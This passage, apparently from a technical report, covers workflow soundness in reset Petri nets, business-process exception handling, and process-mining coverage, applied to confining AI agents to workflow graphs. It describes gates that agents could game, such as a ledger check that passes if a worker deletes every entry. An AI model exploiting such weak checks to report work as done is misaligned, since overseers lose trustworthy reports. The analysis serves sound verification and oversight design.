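Reset arcs can also simulate a test for zero, though less directly. *Soundness of reset workflow nets* (Blondin, Finkel and colleagues, 2024) pairs each counter with a second place, so that the two together hold k tokens. Adding one to the counter moves a token out of the partner place, and subtracting one moves it back. To test for zero, the net resets the counter and continues as if it had been empty. Resetting an empty counter changes nothing, but if k is 5 and the counter held 2 tokens, the reset removes both, and no later step can bring the total back above 3. The net can therefore finish with all k tokens in the partner place only if every zero test was correct. No algorithm can decide whether a reset net reaches an exact marking, because it could then also decide whether a two-counter machine halts, which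 is impossible.

Soundness depends on exact markings, because a case must end with one token in end and none anywhere else. For easy soundness, van der Aalst and his co-authors build a workflow around an arbitrary reset net. The workflow's last transition removes exactly the tokens of one chosen marking and puts a token in end. Any extra tokens stay behind, so the workflow can reach [end] only if the inner net can reach the chosen marking. *Soundness of Workflow Nets with Reset Arcs*, by van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues, gives the more intricate construction needed for ordinary soundness.

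Software can still check parts of soundness. It can decide whether a reset net can reach *at least* a given set of tokens, which is enough to find every dead transition and to tell whether a case can close with work left over. It would therefore always catch the missing reset arc on c4. For a single case, Blondin and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the remaining requirement, that a case never gets stuck before the end. Even the decidable questions can take an extreme amount of computation. *Acyclic Petri and Workflow Nets with Resets* (Chistikov, Czerwiński and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the worst case they are as hard as reachability in a plain net.

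### The 2024 results on reset workflow nets

Blondin and his co-authors proved that generalised soundness, which requires that any number of cases started together can all finish, is also undecidable for reset workflow nets, although it is easier to decide than ordinary soundness in plain nets. None of the eight notions of soundness is therefore decidable for reset workflow nets. The proof builds a workflow around a two-counter machine so that the workflow is generalised sound exactly when the machine never reaches its target. The number of cases in the start place sets k, the limit on the counters, so a requirement about every number of cases covers counters of every size.

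They also found a decidable property that lies between two undecidable ones. Every generalised sound net has it, and in every net that has it, a single case can always finish. The resulting algorithm correctly returns either "a single case can always finish" or "the net is not generalised sound". For some nets both are true, and the algorithm may return either.

For an agent run, the useful result is whether a single case can always finish. One small net in the paper always lets a single case finish, but when two cases share the net, a reset fired for one can wipe out the other, so only one token reaches the end. This can't happen in software that keeps its cases separate, yet the algorithm could still return "not generalised sound", and the developer wouldn't know whether each case can finish on its own.

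The team extended the property to any number of cases k. When k is above a threshold computable from the net, the extended property is equivalent to soundness for every number of cases up to k, so this form of soundness is decidable for those values of k. Both the threshold and the running time can be astronomically large, which the team acknowledges is an obstacle to immediate use.

### When a particular graph is still checkable

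Van der Aalst and his co-authors point out that a developer needs an answer for only one net, not an algorithm that works for every net. They trace the undecidability of soundness to combining cancellation with places that can hold unlimited tokens. If a net has finitely many reachable markings, software can list them all, even when the net has resets, and check every notion of soundness except generalised soundness. The net with withdrawals but no messages has only 17 reachable markings. If the office accepts at most five unread messages at a time, the larger net has 15 × 6 + 2 = 92.

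The developer first has to know that the list is finite, and this too is undecidable in general. Dufourd, Jancar and Schnoebelen (1999) proved this for nets with three reset arcs in *Boundedness of reset P/T nets*. But a simple test can often show that the list is finite. The developer tries to give each place a positive weight so that no transition increases the total weight of the tokens. In the withdrawal net, a weight of 3 for start and 1 for every other place works. Registration turns one token of weight 3 into three of weight 1, archiving turns three tokens into one, and every other step keeps the total the same or lowers it. The total never exceeds 3, so the number of markings is finite. Reset arcs only remove tokens and inhibitor arcs only block steps, so neither can raise the total. The test fails with unlimited messages because each new message raises the total whatever the weights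 are.

Finding such weights is a linear programming problem. In *Verifying generalised and structural soundness of workflow nets via relaxations*, Blondin, Mazowiecki and Offtermatt use an equivalent test for plain nets and show that it takes polynomial time.

Another option is to forbid loops. Chistikov and his co-authors study workflow nets whose ordinary arcs form no cycle, though a late step may still reset an early place. These nets have finitely many reachable markings, and deciding whether a given marking is reachable is PSPACE-complete, the same complexity as generalised soundness for plain nets. They leave soundness to future work, but it is decidable for these nets because the reachable markings are finite. To meet this restriction, the complaint net would need its "reject" loop written out as a fixed number of rounds.

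Block structure also works. If every parallel split has a matching join and each block has one entry and one exit, each block passes on one token for each token it receives. A single case never puts two tokens in the same place, so the number of markings is finite. Cancellation is safest when it covers a whole block. For example, if a step resets only the questionnaire branch, "archive" can never run because no token reaches q3.

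Software can also shrink a net before checking it. Wynn, Verbeek and colleagues propose rules for this in *Soundness-preserving Reduction Rules for Reset Workflow Nets*. One such rule, which van der Aalst and his co-authors illustrate, merges two consecutive places if the step between them has no reset or inhibitor arcs and the same transitions reset both places. In the withdrawal net, this merges c1, c2 and c3 into one place and q1 and q2 into another, which cuts the number of markings from 17 to 8. If the designer had forgotten to reset c2, the rule wouldn't merge it with c1 or c3, and the unmerged places would point to the mistake.

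### How counters and branches multiply the states

A finite list of markings can still be far too long. Suppose the office may reprocess a complaint at most twice before a person settles it. Registration puts two tokens in a new place r, and each rejection removes one. Archiving and withdrawing have to reset r because the number of tokens left varies, so even a simple retry limit is a natural use for reset arcs. Each of the 15 intermediate markings now has three versions, with zero, one or two tokens in r.

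| Graph | Markings |
|---|---|
| Complaint net with withdrawal | 17 |
| The same, with at most two repeats | 47 |
| The same, with at most two repeats and five unread messages | 272 |
| Ten parallel branches with five positions each | 9.8 million |
| The same, with three retries shared by all branches | 39 million |
| The same, with three retries for each branch | 10 trillion |

The shared counter has four possible values, so it multiplies the number of markings by at most four. Separate counters multiply it by four for each branch, or by about a million for ten branches. A program that examines a million markings a second would need about ten seconds for the ten branches without retries, 40 seconds with a shared counter and four months with separate counters.

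Software can avoid much of this growth if the branches meet only at the split and the join, because it can then check each branch separately, using ten lists of 20 markings. This shortcut fails if a step in one branch can cancel work in another.

Agentproof, the checker that Xavier and colleagues built for agent frameworks, follows one path at a time. This keeps its work proportional to the size of the graph, but it also means Agentproof can't check whether cancelling one parallel branch leaves another running.

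### Bounded retries and repair edges

A limit on the length of a run is easy to prove when steps can only be retried. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) proposes a design that gives each step a fixed number of retries. A step with b retries runs at most b + 1 times, and nothing can reopen it once it has succeeded or finally failed. The design therefore doesn't allow a finished step to be redone when a later step reveals a fault in its work. Adding up the maximum number of runs for each step gives a limit for the whole run.

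*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a system that allows this kind of repair. Each step has a worker (usually an AI agent), a gate that decides whether the work passes, and a budget of attempts. The steps form a graph without cycles. If a step uses up its attempts without passing, a *repair edge* can send the run back to an earlier step. That step and everything downstream of it then run again with full budgets. In the complaints office, if the fact check kept rejecting the reply, the run could return to the evaluation the reply was based on.

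Restoring a spent budget is, in Petri net terms, the work of a reset arc. It also breaks the obvious proof that the run must stop, because the number of remaining attempts can go up again. The remedy in *Bounded Loops* is a limit R on the number of repairs in the whole run, which nothing restores. The proof ranks each state by two numbers, the repairs left and the attempts left, and compares the repairs first. An attempt lowers the second number. A repair may raise the second, but it lowers the first. Such a pair can't keep falling forever, so the run ends. If step v has a budget of m_v attempts, then

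total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (sum of m_v over all steps)

A workflow with four steps and three attempts per step can make up to 12 attempts without repairs, or 36 with two repairs (R = 2). The developer can calculate these limits before the run starts. Chen and colleagues cite a runaway loop that cost $47,000, where a bounded run should have cost less than $50.

The paper requires the repair limit to be global. If each step had its own repair counter, and a repair restored that counter along with the other budgets, a legal check that requires a longer letter and a style check that requires a shorter one could send the draft back forever, each repair restoring the other check's counter. The proof only needs counters that no repair restores, so separate counters that met this condition would also end the run, with their sum in place of R. A restart must not restore the count either, so the engine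 reads it from the run's log instead of keeping it in memory. When the team removed this safeguard as an experiment, the test that should have failed never finished.

The theorem assumes that every call to a worker or gate returns and that no step is waiting for a person's approval. A trial under these conditions tested the software's arithmetic, but not any agent's ability, using a scripted worker that repaired one faulty record per attempt. With a ceiling of ten attempts, the number of attempts matched the prediction for all nine workloads, and the runs with 12 and 16 faulty records stopped at ten.

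### Why the proof stops short of soundness

Bhardwaj and colleagues give two reasons for proving termination instead of soundness. First, termination remains decidable in nets with reset arcs, while soundness does not. Second, an operator needs to know how much work a run could involve before authorising it, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't include that information.

Each of these graphs has finitely many control states, because its budgets and number of repairs are finite and its steps form no cycle. Software could in principle list those states. Soundness becomes undecidable when cancellation is combined with places that can hold an unlimited number of tokens, so the argument from undecidability is weaker for these graphs.

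A better argument is that soundness would add little. The system reports DONE when every step has passed and HALT when it gives up. If only DONE counts as the end, no graph whose gates can reject work is sound, because a run that has used all its attempts and repairs can no longer reach DONE. If HALT also counts, the termination theorem already guarantees that every run reaches an end, under the same assumptions. How often runs end in DONE depends on the workers, which the graph doesn't describe. During the project, one loop used up its budget and reported HALT on every run because the agent process was returning empty output.

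A gate can't read the worker's account of what it did, and the worker can't change the gate's code. The paper proves that if a run reports DONE, its log contains a passing verdict from every step's gate. The worker's own claim to have finished plays no part in the decision.

This guarantee depends on how well the gates work. In their own catalogue, Bhardwaj and his co-authors found 47 gates that could pass even when what they were meant to check was missing. One gate for reconciling accounts required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so a worker could pass by deleting every entry. After repairs, the gates rejected all 209 deliberately damaged outputs in the test set, but when the team froze the gates and tried new kinds of damage, 23.3% got through.

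Retries make an unreliable gate riskier, since each attempt gives bad work another chance to pass. Suppose a gate wrongly accepts 5% of bad outputs, independently each time, and the worker produces only bad outputs. The chance that one passes within three attempts is 14%. If two repairs each restore the three attempts, for nine in total, the chance rises to 37%.

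## How business process systems handle exceptions

Workflow engineers encountered cases that did not fit their process models long before anyone confined an AI agent to a workflow. In the 1970s, researchers built office systems that followed explicit process models, and three pioneers independently chose variants of Petri nets for them. Few of these systems succeeded, and research almost stopped for a decade. Van der Aalst, in *Challenges in Business Process Management*, attributes this partly to slow networks and poor interfaces, and partly to systems that were "too rigid to be used by people in the workplace". Systems were still too rigid in the 1990s, after most of the technical obstacles had gone, so engineers began working on how to handle cases that depart from the model.

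### Expected and unexpected exceptions

An exception is *expected* if someone foresaw that kind of event and wrote a handler for it (a procedure that runs when the event occurs). Otherwise it is *unexpected*. The same event can be either, depending on the design. For example, a withdrawn complaint is unexpected in the four-step graph but becomes expected once the designer adds a withdrawal step with its reset arcs.

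A predeclared workflow can in principle contain any number of exception handlers, and a handler raises coverage if it brings a case to a successful end. In practice, van der Aalst, Weske and Grünbauer write in *Case Handling*, a model meant to capture every exception becomes too complex to maintain, while a simple model supports only an idealised version of the process, so staff have to bypass the system.

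### Five kinds of event and three decisions

In *Workflow Exception Patterns*, Russell, van der Aalst and ter Hofstede (2006) keep exception handlers out of the main graph so that it shows only the normal sequence of work. They searched the literature and commercial products for events that software can detect and sorted them into five types. A *work item* here is one task in one case, such as evaluating a particular complaint.

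- *Work item failure.* The item can't go any further, perhaps because a program crashes or the person doing it gives up.
- *Deadline expiry.* Nobody has started or finished the item in time.
- *Resource unavailability.* The item needs data that is missing, or no suitable person is free to do it.
- *External trigger.* A signal arrives from outside the item, often from another process, and affects it.
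- *Constraint violation.* The case breaks a rule that should always hold, such as a credit limit.

A handler then must specify what happens to the work item, to the rest of the case, and to the effects of the exception. The options for the work item depend on how far it has progressed. There are four if the software has only offered it to staff, five if one person has accepted it, and six if that person has started it, for 15 in total. The options include restarting the item, giving it to someone else, and two ways of ending it early. *Force-fail* marks the item as failed and triggers none of the steps after it, while *force-complete* marks it as completed and triggers all of them.

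The case can continue, or the handler can remove some or all of the remaining work items, either from that case or from every running case of the same process. The handler can ignore the effects of the exception, roll them back or compensate for them. That gives 15 × 3 × 3 = 135 combinations, many of which make no sense for a given type of event.

Suppose a customer complains about a delivery charge and asks for a refund. Handlers might deal with five possible problems like this:

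| Event | Type | Work item | Case | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accounts program crashes while a clerk processes the complaint | Work item failure | Restart | Continue | Roll back the half-finished entries |
| A clerk has not finished the evaluation after five days | Deadline expiry | Give to another clerk | Continue | Compensate with a small credit |
| The clerk who accepted the check falls ill before starting | Resource unavailability | Offer to other clerks | Continue | None |
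| The customer withdraws | External trigger | Force-fail | Remove remaining items | Compensate by cancelling the refund |
| The refund exceeds the original charge | Constraint violation | Restart | Continue | Roll back the entry |

Keeping handlers outside the graph makes the graph easier to read, but a soundness check on the graph then doesn't cover them. If a handler force-fails "process questionnaire" and lets the case continue, the archive step waits forever, even though the complaint net is sound. Force-completing the item avoids the deadlock but archives a complaint whose questionnaire nobody processed. To keep the soundness guarantee, the designer has to translate the handlers into the net as well.

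Few of these ideas were in commercial products by 2006. Russell and colleagues examined five workflow products and three process modelling languages, and found wide support only for handling missed deadlines. Two of the five products could handle a failed work item. None of the products or languages could handle an unavailable resource.

### Compensation and long-running transactions

Rollback comes from databases. A database *transaction* groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does, and other users don't see the changes until it finishes. This works for changes that take milliseconds, but a complaint can stay open for weeks, and the office can't lock a customer's account for that long.

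Engineers therefore split long-running work into short transactions that take effect immediately, and pair each one with a compensating step that reverses it or makes up for it. This sequence is called a *saga*. Russell and colleagues mention Exotica, an early project that brought sagas to the commercial workflow product FlowMark.

A business process system can undo completed steps when a later one fails, but only if somebody has written a compensation for each step, meaning an action that reverses its effect. For example, an office might register a complaint about a broken kettle, reserve a replacement, refund the postage and then fail to find a courier. The software would work backwards through its log of completed steps, charging the postage again, releasing the replacement kettle and marking the registration as cancelled.

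A saga gives up the isolation of a database transaction, so other processes can act on its intermediate results. While a shop has its last kettle reserved for one order, it may tell another customer that kettles are out of stock, and releasing the kettle later doesn't bring that customer back. Compensation may also leave the original problem unsolved. In an example from Russell and colleagues, a warehouse misses its deadline for picking an order. The exception handler reassigns the job, and a compensation step checks whether the order can leave within 48 hours. If it can't, the customer gets a small credit but still has to wait for the goods.

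Database researchers call a step that can be neither compensated nor safely repeated a *pivot*. In a careful design, every step before the pivot has a compensation, and every step after it will eventually succeed if repeated. If the pivot is sending the letter with the final decision, the office should reserve the kettle first and archive the file afterwards. This order lets the office undo its work if something fails before the letter goes out, and finish the remaining steps if something fails later.

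### Worklets: choosing a sub-process during the run

Compensation repairs work already done, but an unusual case may need different work from the start. *Worklets*, by Adams, ter Hofstede and colleagues, attaches a repertoire of small, complete workflows, called worklets, to a task in the main graph. When a case reaches that task, the software uses the case's data to pick a worklet, runs it as a separate case, and copies the results back into the parent case.

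The choice of worklet depends on a tree of *ripple-down rules*, in which general rules come first and exceptions hang beneath them. In a simplified hospital example, a patient with a rash gets the worklet for rashes. When another patient arrives with a rash and a heart rate of 190, the software follows the same rule and picks the rash worklet again. A staff member rejects the choice. An administrator compares this patient's data with those of the patient who prompted the rash rule, and identifies heart rate as the difference that matters. The administrator then adds an exception under the rash rule, "heart rate at least 190", and links it to a worklet for a racing heart. The software can replace the running worklet immediately, and later patients with both symptoms get the right one automatically.

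*Dynamic and Context-Aware Process Adaptation*, a later chapter by Adams, ter Hofstede and colleagues, extends the method to exceptions. A handler, or *exlet*, can suspend a task or a whole case, run a worklet as compensation, and then continue or stop. In the chapter's concert example, the exlet moves the show to a mid-sized venue if tickets sold cover less than 75% of the seats, and to a small one if they cover less than 50%. Below 20%, it suspends the case, runs a cancellation worklet and ends the case. For an exception that nobody anticipated, a person picks an existing exlet, adapts one or builds a new one, and the system keeps the solution for future cases.

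A worklet system whose repertoire is fixed before the run is a predeclared workflow with a many-way branch, but it stops being one if people can add worklets during the run. Günther, Reichert and van der Aalst point out in *Supporting Flexible Processes with Adaptive Workflow and Case Handling* that designers also have to know beforehand which tasks will need flexibility. For example, if the complaint graph has a worklet slot only at "process complaint", it can handle an unusual complaint but not a withdrawal.

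Small worklets are easier to verify than one large graph, which Adams and colleagues count as an advantage. But a worklet may contain a task that calls the same worklet again while some condition holds. If the condition never changes, the calls never end, and checking each worklet separately would not reveal this.

### ADEPT: editing the graph of a running case

ADEPT, a system from the University of Ulm, lets an authorised user change the workflow graph of a single case while it runs. *ADEPTflex* (Reichert and Dadam, 1997) sets out conditions under which the changed graph is still correct, so the user doesn't have to judge this alone.

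Suppose a clerk who has just processed a complaint learns that the parcel never arrived, and wants to query the warehouse before a colleague evaluates the complaint. The clerk gives ADEPT the new task, the data it uses, and the tasks that must come before and after it. ADEPT finds the smallest block of the graph that contains those tasks and places the new task on a parallel branch beside that block. It then adds edges so that the query comes after processing and before evaluation, removes superfluous nodes, and works out which tasks are now ready.

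ADEPT accepts an insertion only if it meets several conditions:

- None of the tasks that must wait for the new one has started.
- Every task named as "before" already precedes every task named as "after", so the new edges can't create a cycle.
- The stretch of graph between them contains only complete loops.
- For every piece of data the new task reads, each possible route to the task includes a step that writes it. Otherwise a form has to ask the user for it.
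- Two parallel branches don't write the same data unless the graph fixes their order, and no step overwrites a value before anything has read it.

If a colleague has already begun the evaluation, ADEPT rejects the clerk's request. It would also reject a query that starts right after registration and must finish before the evaluation, because the evaluation is inside the loop for rejected results and registration is outside it. Reichert and Dadam show that after a permitted insertion, every step is still reachable and the case can still always finish, provided both were true of the original graph.

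Deleting a task can leave later steps without the data they need. If the user deletes the evaluation, for example, the reply lacks its verdict. ADEPT can delete the dependent steps, insert a task that provides the verdict, attach a form to the steps that need the verdict, or abandon the deletion. Users can't delete a task that has started or finished.

If the check rejects the result, the process loops back and the office handles the complaint again, so the clerk has to say whether the warehouse query applies to this round only or to every later round too. Only a temporary change can rely on data from the branch the case took this round, because the next round might take another branch. When the loop starts again, ADEPT uses its change history to remove the temporary changes made inside the loop and any changes that depended on them.

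These checks cover order and data, but the user must judge whether a change is wise. Someone with the right permission could delete the evaluation step and type in a verdict, and the graph would still pass. Günther and colleagues note that organisations can limit such permissions to trained staff. A hospital, for example, might let doctors but not nurses depart from a guideline. The researchers also warn that employees who don't know the whole process will struggle to make even small changes.

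*XRL/Woflan* (Verbeek, van der Aalst and Kumar, 2004) gives each case its own workflow definition, so people can change one case without considering the others. A checker verifies each definition before it runs. Because the cases no longer share a definition, managers find them harder to compare.

### Case handling: letting data drive the work

Conventional workflow systems show workers only the information they need for the current task. Van der Aalst and colleagues compare these workers to a blind surgeon who performs the scheduled operation without seeing the rest of the patient's record. Their alternative, *case handling*, shows the worker the whole case and measures progress by the data in it.

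A data object, such as the date of purchase, can be *mandatory* for an activity, which then can't finish until the object has a value. It can be *restricted*, so that workers may enter it only during certain activities. *Free* objects can change at any time. An activity counts as finished once all its mandatory data are present, no matter who entered them or when. If the complaint letter already answers every question on the questionnaire, a clerk can enter the answers at registration, which completes the questionnaire activity. A system that follows a predefined order of activities would still send the questionnaire unless its designer had included a path that skips it.

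Each activity also has three roles, which determine who may execute it, who may skip it and who may redo it. To skip an activity, the worker must first complete or skip everything before it. Redoing an activity means undoing everything after it, although the old values stay in the form as suggestions. The designer can make an activity irreversible by giving its redo role to nobody. A few roles can replace many explicit branches for trusted customers, corrections and other common exceptions.

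This freedom weakens any guarantee about the order of events, and a careless design can still leave a case stuck. If a value is mandatory for an activity and can be entered only during that activity, but the activity's form omits it, nobody can enter it. Case handling also depends on the data reflecting the work. In health care, for example, a filled-in field doesn't prove that anyone examined the patient. Günther and colleagues contrast health care with insurance claims and customer requests, which they consider a good match for case handling because the outcome consists almost entirely of data in the system.

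### Moving running cases to a changed graph

Sometimes the office changes the procedure for everyone while hundreds of complaints are open. If cases are short, it can finish the open ones under the old graph and use the new graph only for new ones. But an insurance claim may stay open for years, and a new law may apply to it immediately. Reichert, Rinderle and Dadam (2003), in *A Formal Framework For Workflow Type And Instance Changes Under Correctness Constraints*, call it indispensable to apply such changes to long-running cases already under way.

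But the new graph may have no state that matches a case's state in the old one. In the complaint net, the questionnaire and the complaint proceed in parallel. The office might decide to deal with the questionnaire before processing the complaint. Both graphs are sound, but the new one has no state for an open case in [q1, c2], where the office has processed the complaint but hasn't sent the questionnaire. If the software puts the case before the questionnaire, the office will process the complaint again and may pay a second refund. If it puts the case after the processing step, the customer never gets a questionnaire. Copying both tokens into the new graph doesn't solve the problem, because one can reach the end before the other, closing the case while work remains.

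Seven of the 15 intermediate markings in the old net have a counterpart in the new one. In the other eight, the complaint has moved past c1 while the questionnaire is still in q1 or q2. A change in the opposite direction, from this sequence to parallel branches, causes no difficulty because every state of the sequence also exists in the parallel net.

This is the *dynamic change bug*, which *iTasks for a change* (2011) traces to work by Ellis and colleagues in 1995. Van der Aalst writes in *Exterminating the Dynamic Change Bug* that trouble with such changes leads organisations to forbid them or handle them outside the system. ADEPT can check each running case and transfer those that fit the new graph. In the complaints office, the remaining cases have to stay on the old graph only until the questionnaire branch reaches q3. By then, a case in any of the eight unmatched states will have moved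 to a state with a match in the new graph. Reaching q3 could take two weeks if the customer doesn't reply. An agent run that lasts minutes can finish on its old graph, but one that waits for a customer's answer faces the same problem as the office.

### What carries over to AI agents

Many of these mechanisms work regardless of who does the task. A developer can pair an agent's tools with compensations, place irreversible calls after every step that might fail, and store new versions of data without overwriting the old ones, as ADEPT does. The five exception types are a useful checklist for an agent graph. Software can detect the tool errors, empty lookups and unmet preconditions that caused problems for the agents Li and colleagues tested, and send the run to a handler.

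The classification assumes that software detects an exception immediately and can identify its type. That is true of a crash but not of a fluent letter that misstates the refund policy. Human clerks sometimes catch such mistakes because they are doing the work themselves. The worklet rules also improve only because someone rejects a bad choice.

ADEPT's checks could also apply to changes that a model proposes. If a model proposed inserting the warehouse query, software would verify the order of steps and the data before allowing it. The agent would no longer follow a predeclared workflow, but it would have less freedom than an unconstrained agent because every version of its graph would have to pass a check. The check would not establish that the model should have the authority to make the change.

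That authority normally belonged to a person. Reichert and Dadam argue that designers can't predict every exception and that the running system often lacks the knowledge to resolve one, so people must intervene. Commercial products also relied on people. In SAP's workflow software, if a step hits a temporary error and the designer has modelled no follow-up, the work item stays with the person handling it, who can restart it. Adams and colleagues report that TIBCO's product sends items it can't process to a queue, where someone resubmits or deletes them by hand. Even AdaptFlow, a medical prototype that detected exceptions and proposed changes automatically, needed an authorised user to confirm each change.

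A language model could take over some of the work people do in handling exceptions, such as searching for similar past cases. *Exception Handling in Workflow Systems* proposed automating that search with a person still involved. To replace the person entirely, the model would need to see the whole case and be allowed to skip, redo and add steps. Confinement largely prevents this by design, because a narrow view and few tools limit the damage an agent can do.

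Keeping a person in the role takes staff time, and Adams and colleagues complain that most approaches to exceptions demand so much attention from users and administrators that they undercut the efficiency the system was supposed to bring. But an office whose rigid workflow worked well for years may have owed much of that success to clerks who handled the cases the workflow left out. If the office replaces them with a confined agent and assigns nobody to take over when the agent hands off a case, those cases go unresolved.

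## How closely real work follows its process model

Companies, hospitals and public offices keep records that show how often their work departs from the expected path. Most office software logs an entry whenever someone registers a complaint, sends a letter or approves a payment. Before confining an agent to a workflow graph, a developer can compare the graph with last year's records to estimate what share of cases it covers.

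Each line of an *event log* is an *event*, which records at least a case, an activity and a time. A case's *trace* is its events in time order, and cases with the same sequence of activities belong to the same *trace variant*.

### Replaying a case on the net

*Token replay* checks a recorded case against a Petri net. The software puts a token in start and fires the recorded steps in order. If a step needs a token that isn't there, the software supplies one, counts it as missing and carries on. At the finish it takes a token out of end and counts the tokens left elsewhere. Fasolino (2026), in *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department*, gives the usual score, called *fitness*:

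f = ½(1 − m/c) + ½(1 − r/p)

Here m is the number of missing tokens, c the number consumed, r the number remaining and p the number produced.

Suppose a customer's letter already answers every question on the questionnaire, so the clerk doesn't send one. The clerk registers the complaint, processes it, evaluates it and archives the file. The log has four events, but in the complaint net the "skip the check" transition must also fire before archiving. Skipping the check leaves no record, so the software fires that transition itself.

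| Step | Consumed so far | Produced so far | Missing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a token in start | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Register | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Process complaint | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Evaluate | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Skip the check | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Archive | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Take the token from end | 7 | 7 | 1 |

Archiving needs tokens in q3 and c5, but q3 is empty, so m = 1. The token that registration put in q1 never moves, so r = 1. Fitness is ½(1 − 1/7) + ½(1 − 1/7) = 6/7, or about 0.86.

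Software enforcing the net would have stopped this case at the archive, despite its fitness of 0.86. Fitness measures how much of a case fits the net, but a confined agent can only complete a case that fits entirely. If the clerks handled every complaint this way, the log would also have a fitness of 0.86, even though no case would follow the net. The same fault lowers fitness less in a longer case. If the office had rejected its first result and processed the complaint again, leaving out the questionnaire would have given a fitness of 10/11, or 0.91.

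*Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and van der Aalst, 2026) describes the method that has since become standard. An *alignment* is a set of insertions and deletions that turns the recorded trace into one the net allows, and the software looks for the alignment with the lowest total weight. The complaint above needs two insertions, one for sending the questionnaire and one for processing it or timing out. An organisation can set its own weights, so that a missing safety check counts for more than a missing letter. Finding the alignment with the lowest total weight is PSPACE-complete even for sound workflow nets in which no place ever holds more than one token.

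### From traffic fines to hospital patients

Some administrative work is very regular. *Tailoring Machine Learning for Process Mining* (Ceravolo, Barbon Junior and colleagues, 2023) describes a public log of 150,370 road traffic fines, which follow only 231 variants. In the most common variant, which covers 37.6% of the cases, the office creates and sends the fine, records the notification, adds a penalty and passes the debt to collectors. In the second most common, the office creates the fine and the driver pays. Four variants cover 88.3% of the fines, and 17 cover 99%.

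Hospital work can be far less regular. Fasolino analysed 1,754 stays in an emergency department and found 884 variants, although the log has only six kinds of activity. The most common variant covers 4.3% of the stays, and the top ten cover 21.3%. A public log of sepsis patients is even more varied. *Towards Quantifying Privacy in Process Mining* (2020) reports 845 variants among the log's 1,050 cases.

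Loan applications can look fairly repetitive or mostly unique, depending on how researchers prepare the data. The Business Process Intelligence (BPI) Challenge, an annual contest for process analysts, released logs of Dutch loan applications in 2012 and 2017. The 2012 log has 13,087 applications and 262,200 events, and the 2017 log has 31,509 applications and 1,202,267 events, according to *Timeline-based Process Discovery* (2024). *A Novel Approach to Process Discovery with Enhanced Loop Handling* (2024) removes infrequent traces from the 2012 log, leaving 9,333 cases and 612 variants, or distinct sequences of events. *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge* (2024) uses a version of the 2012 log prepared for training prediction models. That version includes more kinds of event, and its 4,685 cases follow 3,790 variants. The same paper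 also uses a Dutch municipality's log in which all but two of the 753 cases are unique.

| Log | Cases | Variants | Variants needed to cover 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic fines | 150,370 | 231 | 3 |
| BPI 2017 loans, application events only | 31,509 | 102 | at most 82 |
| BPI 2012 loans, without infrequent traces | 9,333 | 612 | at most 490 |
| Emergency department | 1,754 | 884 | more than 500 |
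| BPI 2012 loans, version for prediction | 4,685 | 3,790 | at least 2,853 |
| Sepsis patients | 1,050 | 845 | at least 635 |
| BPI 2015, one municipality | 753 | 752 | 602 |

The "at most" and "at least" figures are bounds calculated from the totals. The most common 80% of variants always cover at least 80% of the cases, which gives the upper bounds. The lower bounds follow from the fact that every variant has at least one case. Leaving out 20% of the sepsis patients, or 210 people, therefore removes at most 210 variants, so at least 635 remain.

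Organisations chose to release these logs, so the logs do not represent work in general. *Automated Discovery of Process Models from Event Logs* (2017) compares methods on two collections of logs. The share of distinct traces ranges from 0.2% to 80.6% among the logs in one collection and from 0.01% to 99.9% in the other, so an average would be a poor guide to any particular office.

### Many variants can fit one graph

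A count of variants overstates how irregular the work is, because a single graph can allow many variants. If k tasks can run in parallel, they may appear in a log in k! orders, which is 6 for three tasks and about 3.6 million for ten. A Petri net represents all of these orders with one split and one join. In an example from Ceravolo and colleagues, a patient needs a blood test, an X-ray and a physical test, and all six orders conform equally well.

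The complaint net permits 42 different recorded sequences even if the office never rejects a result, because the questionnaire events can occur at different points among the complaint events. Allowing one rejection brings the total to 188. An office could produce all 188 variants without departing from the net, and the graph's coverage would still be 100%.

Loops have a similar effect. Three of the ten most common variants in Fasolino's log differ only in whether staff checked the patient's vital signs once, twice or three times, so a graph with one loop covers all three.

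How closely cases fit a model also depends on the model's level of detail. *Towards Quantifying Privacy in Process Mining* keeps only the events in the 2017 loan log that concern the application itself. This cuts the average case from about 38 events to fewer than 8, and all 31,509 applications then fall into 102 variants. A developer could write a graph at that level and cover nearly every application, but its broad steps would confine an agent less.

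Another way to find regularity is to discard rare activities. Van der Aalst's *On the Pareto Principle in Process Mining* illustrates this with a log in which all 14,992 cases are unique. Once the rare activities are removed, a few variants account for most of the cases. This filtering is a sensible way to find the main process but a poor way to estimate coverage, because the cases that needed the deleted steps still need them. If one complaint in 50 requires a query to the warehouse, a graph without that query can't complete those complaints.

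### A graph that fits everything

Fasolino also used the Inductive Miner algorithm to derive a Petri net from the emergency department's log. All 1,754 stays fitted the net perfectly on replay (fitness 1.0), but only because the net is permissive. Triage, vital sign checks and medication run in parallel after the patient enters, and a case can skip or repeat any of them, so the net would allow the department to discharge a patient without triage.

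*Precision* measures this looseness. It falls as the model permits more behaviour that never occurs in the log, and is 0.71 for this net. This department had no prescribed process. Fasolino argues that a standardised department would show the reverse pattern, with precision above 0.85, fitness of 0.90 to 0.95 against a prescribed model, and a few deviating cases worth investigating.

The loosest possible Petri net has a single central place, and every activity takes a token from it and puts the token back. Any activity can then happen at any time, so every trace fits and coverage is complete. An agent confined to this net is in effect a free agent with a list of tools. A coverage figure is therefore of little use unless readers also know what the workflow forbids.

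At the opposite extreme, a developer could write a separate path for every variant in the log. This graph fits every recorded case and permits nothing else, so both scores are perfect, but it may do badly on new cases. Good-Turing estimation, a standard method, puts the chance that the next case follows a new variant at the share of recorded cases whose variant occurred only once. For the traffic fines, 100 variants occurred once, so about one new fine in 1,500 would follow a path missing from the graph. The 1,050 sepsis patients followed 845 variants, so at least 640 of them had a path that nobody else shared, since every other variant accounts for at least two patients. By the same estimate, at least 61% of new patients would follow a path missing from a graph that covered every previous patient.

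A useful graph has to generalise, with parallel branches and loops in the right places, so somebody has to judge which unseen paths are acceptable. They can't judge this from the log alone, because it omits both the paths staff would never take and the paths they haven't needed yet.

### When the record is tidier than the work

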